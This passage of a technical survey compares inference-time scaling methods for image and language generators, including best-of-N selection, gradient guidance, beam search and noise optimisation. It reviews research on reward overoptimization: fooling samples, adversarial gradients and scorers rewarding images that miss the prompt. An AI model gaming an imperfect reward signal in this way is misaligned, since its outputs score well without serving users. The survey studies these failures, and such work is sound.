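Scoring a clean estimate adds no network calls, but it takes nearly four times as long as a call and uses about 1.7 times as many arithmetic operations. Best-of-N Guidance scores each picture at four of its 100 steps, so based on these timings, it should take about 15% longer than plain sampling. The measured increase was 14%.

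Gradient guidance scores the sample at every step and then backpropagates through the whole computation. Kim and colleagues ran several methods in the same code on one A100 graphics processor, including DATE, a gradient method that adjusts the encoded prompt during sampling. They generated four pictures per prompt, used ImageReward as the scorer, and averaged the scores over all four pictures. They did not use GenEval for steering.

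| Method | Seconds | Memory (GiB) | ImageReward | GenEval | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 7.1 | 8.9 | −0.001 | 0.426 | 0.313 |
| Universal guidance (gradient) | 57.9 | 28.2 | 0.271 | 0.364 | 0.461 |
| DATE (gradient) | 32.7 | 24.7 | 0.382 | 0.450 | 0.327 |
| LiDAR (scored drafts) | 13.6 | 8.9 | 0.394 | 0.473 | 0.280 |
| Particle resampling | 8.2 | 8.9 | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.155 |
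| Best-of-N Guidance | 8.1 | 8.9 | 0.506 | 0.511 | 0.224 |

LiDAR got a slightly higher reward than either gradient method, and was 2.4 times as fast as DATE and 4.3 times as fast as universal guidance. The gradient methods also used about three times as much memory as LiDAR, and neither would fit on a 24 GB GPU when generating four images at a time. The papers on DATE, LiDAR and Best-of-N Guidance share several authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

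The table has no row for best-of-N at equal time, but the same paper reports the needed results elsewhere. The better of two plain pictures scored 0.396 on ImageReward and 0.481 on GenEval. Producing four pictures this way takes about 14 seconds, the same as LiDAR, and the scores are almost identical to LiDAR's. The best of four scored 0.742 and 0.525. Producing four pictures this way takes about 28 seconds, which is less time than DATE takes and half as long as universal guidance, and the score is much higher than either's.

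On this benchmark, plain selection beat both gradient methods and matched LiDAR at equal time. But the benchmark suits selection, because the base model's pictures already pass GenEval's check 43% of the time, and few of the prompts require a picture that the model would produce only about once in a million samples.

### Steering a group at almost no extra time

Best-of-N Guidance and particle resampling did well in the table because they reuse pictures that the sampler is making anyway. The main test by Kim and colleagues compared these two with plain best-of-N when the user wants one picture. Across two generators, two samplers, three group sizes and three measures, Best-of-N Guidance came first in 29 of the 36 comparisons, including three ties. Six of its seven losses came on SDXL, the stronger generator, mostly on GenEval.

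The test compared the methods at equal numbers of samples, not equal time. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 steps, the extra time hardly matters. The best of four guided pictures had an ImageReward of 0.894, against 0.826 for resampling and 0.742 for plain best-of-4, and 14% more time is not enough for plain sampling to produce a fifth picture. On SDXL with 50 steps, guidance led plain best-of-4 by only 0.009. Going from three plain pictures to four had added 0.080, so the equivalent of a small fraction of a fifth picture would cancel the lead. If scoring takes a similar share of the time on SDXL, the two methods are about level.

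The choice of scorer also matters. When Kim and colleagues steered with HPSv2, the best of four guided pictures scored 0.288 and the best of four plain ones scored 0.287. With HPSv3, a heavier scorer, they scored 7.306 and 7.287, and resampling scored higher than both, at 7.418.

The ranking also depends on whether the user wants one picture or several. Resampling had the higher average in the table, but its four pictures resemble each other. Best-of-N Guidance had the better top picture. Combining them raised the average to 0.706, but the best picture scored 0.833, below the 0.894 of Best-of-N Guidance alone.

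LiDAR makes its drafts before the first picture, and they take the same compute however many pictures follow. Fifty drafts of five steps take 250 network calls, as many as two and a half complete 100-step pictures, so if the user wants one picture, most of the compute goes to drafts. With 50 drafts and two pictures, LiDAR took 10.6 seconds and scored 0.734, no better than plain best-of-4, which took about seven seconds. With nine drafts and four pictures, it took 8.2 seconds and scored 0.866, close to Best-of-N Guidance, which scored 0.894 in 8.1 seconds.

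When more pictures are requested, a fixed number of drafts leaves fewer for each picture. For 32 pictures, making 100 drafts added about a quarter to the time and raised the average ImageReward from −0.012 to 0.405. Best-of-N Guidance took slightly less time and reached 0.854, because each particle can follow the best of the 32.

Some gains take no extra compute. Raising the strength of Best-of-N Guidance from 1 to 6 lifted the average ImageReward from 0.019 to 0.506 in the same four steps. It also reduced variety from 0.319 to 0.224, a loss that a plot of reward against seconds doesn't show.

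### Giving hard cases more of the budget

Best-of-N uses the same number of draws for every prompt, which wastes compute on easy ones. If one prompt succeeds in half of its draws and another in 5%, N must be 59 to give the harder prompt a 95% chance of at least one success, or 118 draws for the pair. Drawing for each prompt until a sample passes takes 2 + 20 = 22 draws on average.

*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built this into a depth-first search. The search denoises one sample and scores its clean estimate along the way. If the score drops below a threshold, it adds noise to return to an earlier stage and tries again, up to a fixed limit. On text-to-image prompts about colours, shapes and positions, it matched best-of-N with up to half the compute, and it spent more on prompts that the base model found harder. The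 scorers were the benchmark's own graders, so the test measures how efficiently the search raises a score, not whether people would prefer the pictures.

Those scorers had no usable derivative. When a scorer has one, Zhang and colleagues combine the tree search with local gradient steps. Each step also follows the base model's density gradient and adds a little fresh noise, to keep the sample near realistic outputs. They tested this on planning a point's path through two very large simulated mazes, with a scorer that penalises any part of the path inside a wall. On the hardest routes, plain sampling rarely produced a valid plan. More gradient steps raised the success rate, and adding tree search took it above 90% in both mazes, with less compute than best-of-N.

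The mazes fit the 1/p law well. A long path has to avoid every wall, so its chance of success shrinks with each turn. The gradient can push each bad stretch out of its wall separately. But a path can get stuck on the wrong side of a wall, where starting over helps and small pushes don't.

In another test, a generator that takes no class label had to produce a requested ImageNet class. Both best-of-N and the tree search started from gradient-guided samples, so the test measures what selection adds to gradient guidance but can't be used to rank selection against guidance. The tree search was more efficient than best-of-N. Using different classifiers for the gradient and the selection also helped. With two classifiers, four samples gave the right class 37.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for eight samples with a single classifier.

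Zhang and colleagues report their savings as ratios and don't define the unit of compute in their main text. If they counted network calls, their figures would understate the time that gradient steps and frequent scoring take.

### Reusing unfinished pictures

Autoregressive image models make it easy to reuse partial work. Infinity-2B, the model Riise and colleagues used, builds an image from coarse to fine in 13 stages, with one network call per stage, and each stage chooses from a finite set of codes. A search algorithm can store the first few stages and continue them in several ways without recomputing them.

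In its main setting, beam search keeps three unfinished pictures. At each of 13 stages, it continues each picture in five ways, runs all 15 versions to the end, scores the results and keeps the three unfinished versions that led to the highest scores. It scores 195 pictures in total.

| Method | Pictures scored | Network calls | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 54 | 702 | 1.41 |
| Beam search | 54 | 377 | 1.46 |
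| Random search | 195 | 2,535 | 1.48 |
| Beam search | 195 | 1,365 | 1.59 |
| Random search | 390 | 5,070 | 1.52 |
| Beam search | 390 | 2,730 | 1.68 |

Beam search is ahead by either measure. It beat random search with half as many pictures, 195 against 390. If the logarithmic trend continued, random search would probably need more than 1,000 pictures to reach 1.59.

Beam search makes 46% fewer network calls than random search, but it saves less time than that. It runs the first stage only 15 times but the last stage 195 times, as often as random search does, and the late stages contain most of the picture. If the work in a stage grew with the square of its number, the saving would be 22%. The gain in quality was also smaller on independent checks. With ImageReward as the scorer on T2I-CompBench++, a newer edition of T2I-CompBench, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other in five of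 six categories. In the sixth, spatial layout, beam search scored 0.30 and random search 0.27.

Riise and colleagues also compare beam search on their 2-billion-parameter model with the random search that Ma and colleagues ran on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev. Beam search reached an ImageReward of 1.59 with 1,365 network calls, and random search reached 1.58 with 2,880. Riise and colleagues acknowledge that calls to such different networks are not comparable. Beam search used more scorer calls, scoring 195 images while random search scored 96.

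Scoring can take a large share of the compute when the scorer is slow. On the same processor, ImageReward took 25 milliseconds per picture and 1.7 GB of memory, while LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, took 500 milliseconds and 15.3 GB. The generator took about 800 milliseconds to make the picture. Using LLaVA-OneVision instead of ImageReward for random search raised the spatial layout score from 0.27 to 0.35, a larger gain than beam search brought, but made almost no difference for colour or texture.

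### When each method is cheaper

When the base model produces the desired output at least about one time in ten, best-of-N is hard to beat with gradient guidance. Generating one image with universal guidance takes as long as generating and scoring eight unguided images, and generating one with DATE takes as long as four to five. Steering a group of samples during a few steps gives better results than best-of-N for about 15% more time, provided that the estimate of the clean image already shows the desired property. These ratios come from one small generator with a fast scorer, so the one-in-ten threshold will differ for other systems.

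From there down to perhaps one in a thousand, methods that build up a rare property in stages have the advantage, as particle resampling did in the toxic-text test. Drafts help less because the number needed still grows as 1/p, even though a five-step draft takes a twentieth of the compute of a 100-step picture.

Below that, gradient guidance reaches a high score with the least compute if the scorer has a useful derivative and the objective consists of many small requirements, as in inpainting or finding a path through a maze. If the scorer is a physics simulation with no derivative, iterated noise search is needed instead.

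A slow scorer makes best-of-N the better choice in more cases, because best-of-N calls the scorer only once per picture. Scoring the clean estimate with LLaVA-OneVision at each of 30 steps would take 15 seconds per picture, not counting any backward pass. In that time, a user of Infinity-2B could make and score about eleven pictures.

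## What selection does when the scorer is wrong

Extra samples help only if the highest-scoring outputs really are better. Selecting the best of N samples can make a flaw at most N times as common as it is in the model's unselected outputs. This limit is strong protection at N = 16 and almost none at N = 10,000.

### One fooling sample in 10,000

The three-wheeled bicycle from earlier is a fooling sample that turns up once in 10,000 draws and gets the scorer's top mark. Suppose the scorer ranks everything else perfectly, the true quality of ordinary samples follows a standard normal distribution, and fooling samples are of average quality, which is zero on this scale.

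| N | Chance of returning a fooling sample | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.76 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

The average score keeps rising as N grows, but true quality peaks at about N = 900. By N = 100,000, the selected sample is no better than a single random draw.

The peak depends on how common the flaw is. If it occurred once in a million samples, the peak would move to about N = 50,000. Users rarely know this rate, and it is hard to measure. Someone who checked 1,000 ordinary samples by hand would miss a one-in-10,000 flaw 90% of the time.

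### The measured rise and fall

Real scorers also make milder errors, and the decline is then more gradual. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was impractical, so they used a scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller scorers, using either best-of-N with N up to 60,000 or reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights.

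The small scorers' marks kept rising, while the large scorer's marks rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these curves fitted the large scorer's marks:

best-of-N: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method and scorer. The best-of-N curve can be written as α · √KL − β · KL. The first term grows with the square root of the divergence, as the best possible gain does when scores are normally distributed, and the second can be read as the loss from the scorer's errors. True quality peaks when the divergence is (α/2β)² and returns to the base model's level at four times that divergence. If the peak were at 6 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 1,100, it would take about 70 billion samples to lose the whole gain.

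The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-N did for the same improvement. The same KL divergence therefore corresponds to different amounts of exploitation in the two methods.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the design with an open language model, scorers of 44 million parameters and a larger scorer as the true objective. Each of 800 prompts had 12,600 candidate answers. In some runs true quality rose and then fell, as in the earlier work. In others the small scorer's ratings conflicted with the larger scorer's from the start, and it was best not to select at all.

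*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) tests best-of-N on school and university exam questions, where the true objective is a correct answer. With Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, and the weakest of four scorers, best-of-8,192 had 5.6% lower accuracy than the base model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A better scorer raised accuracy by 12% on the same problems and by 42% on a harder set called MATH. Drawing thousands of samples is therefore not harmful if the scorer is good enough.

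### Limits on average quality

Huang and colleagues give the first theoretical account of how much best-of-N can lose to a wrong scorer. They measure the scorer's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over samples from the base model. They compare best-of-N with some better distribution π*, and measure how well the base model covers π* by

C = average of π*(x)/p(x) over samples x from π*

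If π* contains only correct bicycle pictures, which make up 20% of the base model's output, each is five times as common under π* as under the base model, so C is 5.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average true reward of best-of-N falls short of π* by at most

C/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term is the risk that no good sample turns up, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the damage from scoring errors. Selection makes no output more than N times as likely, so the average squared error over winners is at most N · ε², and the average error is at most √N · ε.

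In the one-in-10,000 example, scores run from 0 to 1 and the fooling sample deserves 0 but gets 1, so ε² = 0.0001. At N = 16 the bound's error term is 0.04, although the actual loss is only about 0.0016. The bound has to be this loose because it also covers scorers with the same ε² that cause larger losses. For example, a scorer that overrates one output in 16 by 0.04 has the same mean squared error, and a batch of 16 will include such an output 64% of the time. Mean squared error therefore does not distinguish rare large errors from common small ones, and small errors near the top of the ranking can cause more loss at moderate N.

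The best N balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of about ε^(2/3) when C is small. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general, since for every N there is a case with a shortfall of about this size. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of √(C · ε²). Leaving out constants, best-of-N's shortfall is 0.046 and the lower bound for any method is 0.01 when ε = 0.01, and they fall to 0.01 and 0.001 when ε = 0.001.

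The difficulty is that N has two jobs. A large N finds good samples, and a small N keeps the result close to the base model. Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses a separate number β for the second job:

1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average exactly 1.
3. Go through the samples and accept each with probability weight/M, where M is the weight of the highest possible score. Return the first accepted sample.
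4. If none passes, return one further sample.

Suppose four bicycle pictures score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. With a top score of 1 and β = 0.2, the cutoff is 1/3, and the pictures' chances of acceptance are 0%, 25%, 85% and 10%. Best-of-4 would always return the third picture, while the pessimistic rule usually returns it but sometimes returns the second or fourth.

The protection comes from the weights, which rise linearly with the score. However large N is, no output can become more than 1 + 1/β times likelier on this scale, which is six times for β = 0.2. A one-in-10,000 flaw would then appear at most about 0.06% of the time. The reward-tilted distribution of the same strength (λ = 5 in its formula) can make an output up to exp(5), or about 148, times likelier. The tilted distribution is ideal when the scorer is right, but Huang and colleagues point out that it can miss the limit at every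 strength.

With a well-chosen β, the pessimistic rule reaches the limit up to a constant factor, but it needs about 1/ε samples, while best-of-N needs about ε^(−2/3). For ε = 0.01, that is 100 samples compared with 22. For a fixed β, the rule's guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. If its performance starts out better than the guarantee, it can still decline as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

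In the tests with Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples, the pessimistic rule had higher accuracy than best-of-N in 8 of 12 combinations of task and scorer, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. On the school maths problems with the weakest scorer, it gained 0.9% while best-of-N lost 5.6%. The comparison favours the pessimistic rule because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the pessimistic rule, because it either was more accurate or used fewer samples.

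Huang and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too easy a test of best-of-N. If an answer is either right or wrong, the ideal π* raises every right answer by the same factor, so no single output is much harder to reach than the average. They prove that best-of-N with a suitable N also comes close to the limit in that case. For the bicycle pictures with C = 5 and ε = 0.01, a suitable N is about 5 · ln(100) ≈ 23.

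### When a fall is unavoidable

These bounds concern the worst case. Khalaf and colleagues ask what shape the curve of true quality takes for a given scorer as N increases. They replace each score with its percentile u among base samples and let r(u) be the average true quality at that percentile. Best-of-N then has an average true quality of

f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

Their theorem is narrower than their claim that reward hacking is inevitable for best-of-N and a broad class of related methods. They prove that true quality, f, changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. It rises and then falls only if higher scores go with better quality at the bottom of the ranking but worse quality at the very top. With such a scorer, true quality does fall once N is large enough.

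Even this version needs another condition. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose an output is good if its percentile is between 30 and 60 or between 98.5 and 99.5, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-N returns a good output 31% of the time at N = 1, 9% at N = 8, 39% at N = 100 and less than 1% at N = 1,000, so the curve turns more than once. The proof wrongly applies a classical result about sign changes in a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The conclusion holds if r(u) has at most one peak or one dip, which is plausible for many scorers but needs checking.

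Their remedy, HedgeTune, finds the best N from a set of outputs for which both the score and the true quality are known. Differentiating f(N) and setting the result to zero gives

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The bracket is zero at u = exp(−1/N), which is the 94th percentile for N = 16. A slightly larger N shifts probability from outputs below this percentile to outputs above it, and at the best N the gain above equals the loss below.

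The same approach can set the strength of soft best-of-N, which draws N samples and picks one at random with weights exp(λ · score). In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with the best λ chose answers with about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N did.

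They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. When the scores are percentiles, its divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats more than that of the tilted distribution with the same average score. As μ grows, true quality can rise and then fall in the same way, so approximating the tilted distribution does not avoid the problem.

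HedgeTune is only as good as its calibration data. People or a slower, better scorer must supply the true quality of each output, and a rare flaw may not appear in the data. A set of 12,600 labelled outputs has a 28% chance of containing no example of the one-in-10,000 flaw, and HedgeTune would then recommend too large an N.

### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N because they measure success and error differently. Like Gui and colleagues, they use the win rate against the base model, which requires only a ranking of samples, but they judge wins by the true objective. They measure the scorer's error by ε_pw, the probability that the scorer and the true objective disagree about which of two random base samples is better. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not ε_pw or the sample that best-of-N selects.

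They measure coverage by asking how much of π* lies beyond an M-fold increase over the base model:

E_M = average of max(0, π*(x)/p(x) − M) over samples x from the base model

Up to logarithmic factors, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of π* by at most N · ε_pw + E_N. The first term is again the damage from the scorer's errors, but it now grows in proportion to N. The second is the part of π* that N samples cannot reach. The lower bound for any method that can only draw and score samples has the same form, with N replaced by the M that minimizes the bound. Best-of-N with the best N is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors.

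The proof compares best-of-N with a hypothetical procedure that imitates a capped version of π* by accepting or rejecting the same N samples. Best-of-N always does at least as well by the scorer's measure, because it picks the sample with the highest score. That leaves the gap between the scorer's win rate and the true one, which the N-fold ceiling limits.

This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, whose unfavourable examples rely on outputs that are rare under the base model but have a high true reward. Missing an output worth 50 times as much as a good ordinary one lowers the average reward a lot. It barely affects the win rate, because an output at the 99th percentile already beats 99% of base samples.

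| Analysis | Measure of success | Measure of scorer error | Result for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Average true reward | Average squared error | Suboptimal in general, even with a good N |
| Sriraman and Block | Win rate against the base model | Share of pairs ranked wrongly | Optimal up to a logarithm with the best N |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Average true reward | True quality at each score percentile | One turning point at most, if quality has a single peak or dip |

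The choice between the first two rows depends on the task. Win rate suits a chat assistant whose users compare answers. Average reward is better for drug discovery, where one exceptional molecule may be worth more than a thousand decent ones. A small ε_pw does not guarantee a good average reward. Conversely, Sriraman and Block prove that the pessimistic rule can do arbitrarily worse than their method on win rate.

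In both analyses, best-of-N gets worse when N is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy draws N samples, takes the top 1/M of them by score, and returns one of these at random. With M = 16 and N = 10,000, it picks from the best 625. On average, one of the 10,000 samples fools the scorer, so the method returns such a sample with probability 1/625, or 0.16%, the same as best-of-16. Best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

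However, most of the extra samples add little. With a perfect scorer, the method's win rate approaches 1 − 1/(2M), or 96.9% for M = 16, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. As N grows, the method becomes a threshold rule that accepts any sample in the top sixteenth. Someone who already knew the threshold would need only 16 draws on average, so the other draws serve to locate it. Users still have to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where nobody needs protection against a large N.

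### Errors with heavy tails

Selecting from more samples can still raise true quality when the scorer makes errors. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both standard normal. On average, half of the winner's score is then true quality. The winner's average true quality is 1.25 for best-of-16 and 2.72 for best-of-10,000. It keeps rising with N, but more slowly than it would with an error-free scorer.

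The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. The highest scores then come almost entirely from errors. If the errors are independent of true quality, the winner's average true quality returns to the base model's level as N grows. The fooling samples in the first table behave the same way.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a tight limit on KL divergence does not always prevent the score from rising without a gain in the true objective. If scores are heavy-tailed, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. Suppose a base sample scores above t with probability 1/t², and a method returns a sample scoring above one million once in 1,000 cases and an ordinary sample otherwise. The average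 score rises by about 2,000, but the divergence is only 0.02 nats. If the high scores come from errors, the true objective does not improve.

A small divergence still limits the harm in this example, because 99.9% of the outputs are ordinary, but it doesn't show that a higher score means a better output. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, Kwa and colleagues find that relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The language-model scorers they measured looked light-tailed, so the theorem is mainly a warning about other and future scorers.

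### Lost variety in pictures

The verifier hacking that Ma and colleagues observed shows that a scorer can do harm even when it scores each picture correctly. For each ImageNet picture, they generated up to 256 candidates and kept the one that a classifier most confidently assigned to the requested class. They evaluated the results in sets of 50,000. As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score, which is higher for pictures that a classifier recognises easily, kept improving. FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, improved at first and then got worse.

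Changes in precision and recall explain the split. Precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that look like real ones, rose, while recall, the share of the variety in real pictures that the generated set covers, fell. The classifier rates one picture at a time, so its scores don't reward variety across the set, and pictures of a hammer, for example, all come out much the same.

In local search with large steps, FID also began to worsen after about 1,000 function evaluations. Ma and colleagues suggest using scorers that rate a whole set of pictures. As a proof of concept, they used FID itself, keeping running statistics of the pictures already chosen and adding whichever candidates brought the set closest to real images. FID then improved with more search, but the search was optimizing the final measure directly, which is rarely possible in practice.

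The damage was smaller with text prompts. Random search on FLUX.1-dev with the Aesthetic scorer raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38 and lowered CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 0.71 to 0.69. Searching with CLIPScore raised CLIPScore to 0.82 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. Gemini's independent grade still rose by a little under two points in both cases. On T2I-CompBench the Aesthetic scorer did more harm, lowering the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58.

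Ma and colleagues attribute the mild losses to the fact that search leaves the network unchanged. The base model could have produced every selected picture, and search only shifts the mix towards pictures that score highly. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which extensive fine-tuning against the same kinds of scorer made the model collapse into a single high-scoring style.

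The explanation is strongest for random search. With 96 pictures per prompt, the chance of returning a flaw that the base model produces once in 10,000 pictures is at most 1%. Staying within the base distribution does not remove flaws that the base model already produces, and with enough draws selection will find them. The explanation is weaker for local search because the N-fold ceiling does not apply to it.

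## Whether gradients exploit a wrong scorer more than selection does

Best-of-N returns one of N ordinary draws from the base model, so it can make a flaw at most N times as common. Gradient guidance and gradient noise optimisation construct new outputs, so this limit does not apply to them. Researchers who propose rival methods often say that gradients exploit the scorer more than selection does. There is a good geometric argument for this claim, but the published tests support it less strongly because most of them change several things at once.

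### What a gradient finds that sampling misses

The advantage of a gradient step over a random step of the same length grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is larger for pixels than for noise. A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 values, so a small step along the scorer's gradient raises the score about 887 times as much as a typical random step. The best of 1,000 random steps raises it less than half a percent as much as the gradient step does.

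Neural networks have *adversarial examples*, inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that still alter the output a great deal. Each pixel moves slightly in whichever direction raises the score, and hundreds of thousands of tiny gains add up. Independent draws almost never have so many pixels shifted in directions that raise the score. When selection goes wrong, it usually returns a sample with a flaw that the base model sometimes produces anyway, such as a third wheel.

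In gradient guidance, the scorer's derivative passes back through the generator before it changes the picture. Ideally, the generator lets through only features that still vary among the possible finished pictures, which would remove most of an adversarial change such as a faint speckle pattern. How much survives in practice depends on the accuracy of the clean estimate and the strength of the guidance.

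### Some generators filter the gradient better than others

The accuracy of the clean estimate depends on what the network learned to predict, according to Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*. From a partly denoised picture x(t), a network can predict the noise, the direction from noise to picture, or the finished picture. The clean estimate then comes from one of these formulas:

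- noise: (x(t) − (1 − t) · noise) / t
- direction: x(t) + (1 − t) · direction
- picture: the prediction itself

An error of size δ in the network's output becomes an error in the clean estimate of δ · (1 − t)/t if the network predicts the noise, δ · (1 − t) if it predicts the velocity, and δ if it predicts the picture. At t = 0.05, when the picture is still almost all noise, these are 19δ, 0.95δ and δ. Lee and Lee prove that the accumulated error has no upper limit with noise prediction as sampling starts closer to t = 0, but stays bounded with picture prediction.

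Based on these factors alone, a network that predicts the direction should do slightly better than one that predicts the picture, but Lee and Lee rank it lower. The rest of their argument is that δ is larger when a network has to predict noise, because noise fills the whole space of pixel values, while real pictures fill only a thin slice of it.

One experiment used a toy problem in which all the real data lie on two crossed lines, placed in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. It compared three small networks that differed only in whether they predicted the picture, the direction or the noise. Under strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the samples from the picture-predicting network stayed close to the lines, compared with 21.5% for the direction-predicting network and 0.5% for the noise-predicting one.

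In their test on real image models, Lee and Lee split 30 ImageNet bird classes into 143 species, steered towards each species with one classifier's gradient, and checked the result with another classifier, a precaution they credit to Shen and colleagues (2024). They used FID to measure the distance between the guided pictures and real photographs of the species. When guidance was strong enough for the checking classifier to recognise the species 26.6% of the time, the distance was 32.9 for JiT-H, which predicts the picture, 34.7 for SiT, which predicts the direction, and 38.1 for DiT, which predicts the noise. SiT and DiT have the same architecture, size and training data, so their gap of 3.4 is the cleanest evidence that the prediction target matters. JiT-H is larger and works on pixels instead of a compressed picture, so its lead may have other causes.

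Stronger guidance raised the classifier's accuracy for every model but did not always improve realism. The distance for PixelFlow, which predicts the direction, fell from 44.1 without this guidance to 36.2 and then rose to 47.7. The same thing happens in best-of-N as N grows. At its strongest setting, DiT beat JiT-H on accuracy, 29.6% to 26.0%, but many of its pictures shared one pose and a dark background. Lee and Lee found that only two of 17 recent papers on such guidance report any measure that would reveal this damage.

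They never compare guidance with selection, but their results mean that the answer for one generator may not hold for another. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL predict noise, so gradients may look worse in guidance tests on these models than on newer ones.

### Noise that follows the gradient

Gradient noise optimisation avoids the errors of the clean estimate, but it can produce noise unlike any the generator was trained on. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested direct noise optimisation (DNO), which differentiates the score through all the sampling steps. It ran DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 rounds per picture, adjusting both the starting noise and the noise added at every step, with DNO's own penalty on untypical noise switched on.

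When DNO optimized the Aesthetic Score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. Zhai and colleagues also used very crude scorers, which make exploitation easy to see. A scorer for darkness led to almost completely black pictures, one of which lacked the white cat the prompt asked for. A scorer for brightness, with prompts for black animals, led to washed-out white ones.

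Their explanation is that scorers trained on ordinary pictures become unreliable on unusual ones. This fits the missing fly but not the black pictures, which really are dark and which the scorer rated correctly. The darkness score leaves out everything else the user wanted, so even a perfect measurement of darkness would lead to the same result.

Why didn't the penalty on untypical noise help? Zhai and colleagues argue that a small change in the noise can cause a large change in the picture, and they show examples. They also offer a proof, which replaces the sampler with a simple process that multiplies its value by a number θ at every step and adds fresh noise of variance σ². For two starting noises z₁ and z₂ and many steps, the divergence between the resulting distributions is close to

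(θ² − 1)/(2σ²) · (z₁ − z₂)²

The divergence grows without limit as θ grows. But with σ = 1 and a noise difference of 0.1, it is only 0.001 nats at θ = 1.1 and reaches 0.5 only at θ = 10. Multiplying values by ten at each of 100 steps would produce numbers with a hundred digits, whereas image samplers keep their values in a narrow range. The example pictures are therefore better evidence than the proof.

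Their remedy, MIRA, replaces the penalty on noise with one meant to control the picture. At each round, it lowers

−score + β · (S₀ − S)

where S adds up, over all the sampling steps, the squared length of the density gradient times σ_t², with σ_t as the noise level at step t. S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. Zhai and colleagues derive this as a stand-in for the KL divergence between the pictures that the sampler can make from the optimised noise and those it can make from the original noise. They leave open how close the stand-in is.

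That divergence differs from the distance to the base model, because fresh random noise gives an ordinary picture that is far from anything the original noise would have produced. The algorithm also departs from the derivation. It computes S₀ once at the start, so S₀ is a constant and drops out of the derivative, and the penalty pushes S up whatever the original picture was. With the usual definitions, each term in S is the squared length of the noise that the network predicts. If the noise contains a pattern, such as a dark patch, the network treats the pattern as part of the picture and predicts less noise, which lowers S. MIRA may therefore work mainly by keeping patterns out of the noise.

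MIRA's pictures stayed closer than DNO's to those of plain Stable Diffusion. On CMMD, a measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, MIRA's were 0.063 from a set of 900 plain Stable Diffusion pictures, and DNO's were 0.281 from it. Zhai and colleagues also asked 100 anonymous volunteers which of two pictures they would rather get for a given prompt. The volunteers chose MIRA over DNO 80.3% of the time when both optimised the Aesthetic Score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 55.75% of the time on SDXL, with a different scorer (HPSv2) and other prompts.

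### Less exploitable and less flexible

A diagram by Zhai and colleagues shows best-of-N as hard to exploit but inflexible, DNO as flexible but easy to exploit, and MIRA as flexible and hard to exploit. Their experiments partly test this. The table gives average scores on 45 animal prompts and the share of prompts on which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred each method's picture to a plain one.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | Preferred to plain | Darkness | Preferred to plain |
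|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 5.37 | | 0.09 | |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 56% | 0.35 | 61% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 42% | 1.04 | 67% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% | 0.89 | 89% |

DNO got by far the highest Aesthetic Score, but the judge preferred plain samples to its pictures. Best-of-50 raised the score much less, and the judge preferred its pictures to plain samples. This supports the view that DNO exploits this scorer more than best-of-50 does, but the gap between them is only six pictures (25 against 19) across 45 prompts. The gap between MIRA and best-of-50 is only two pictures.

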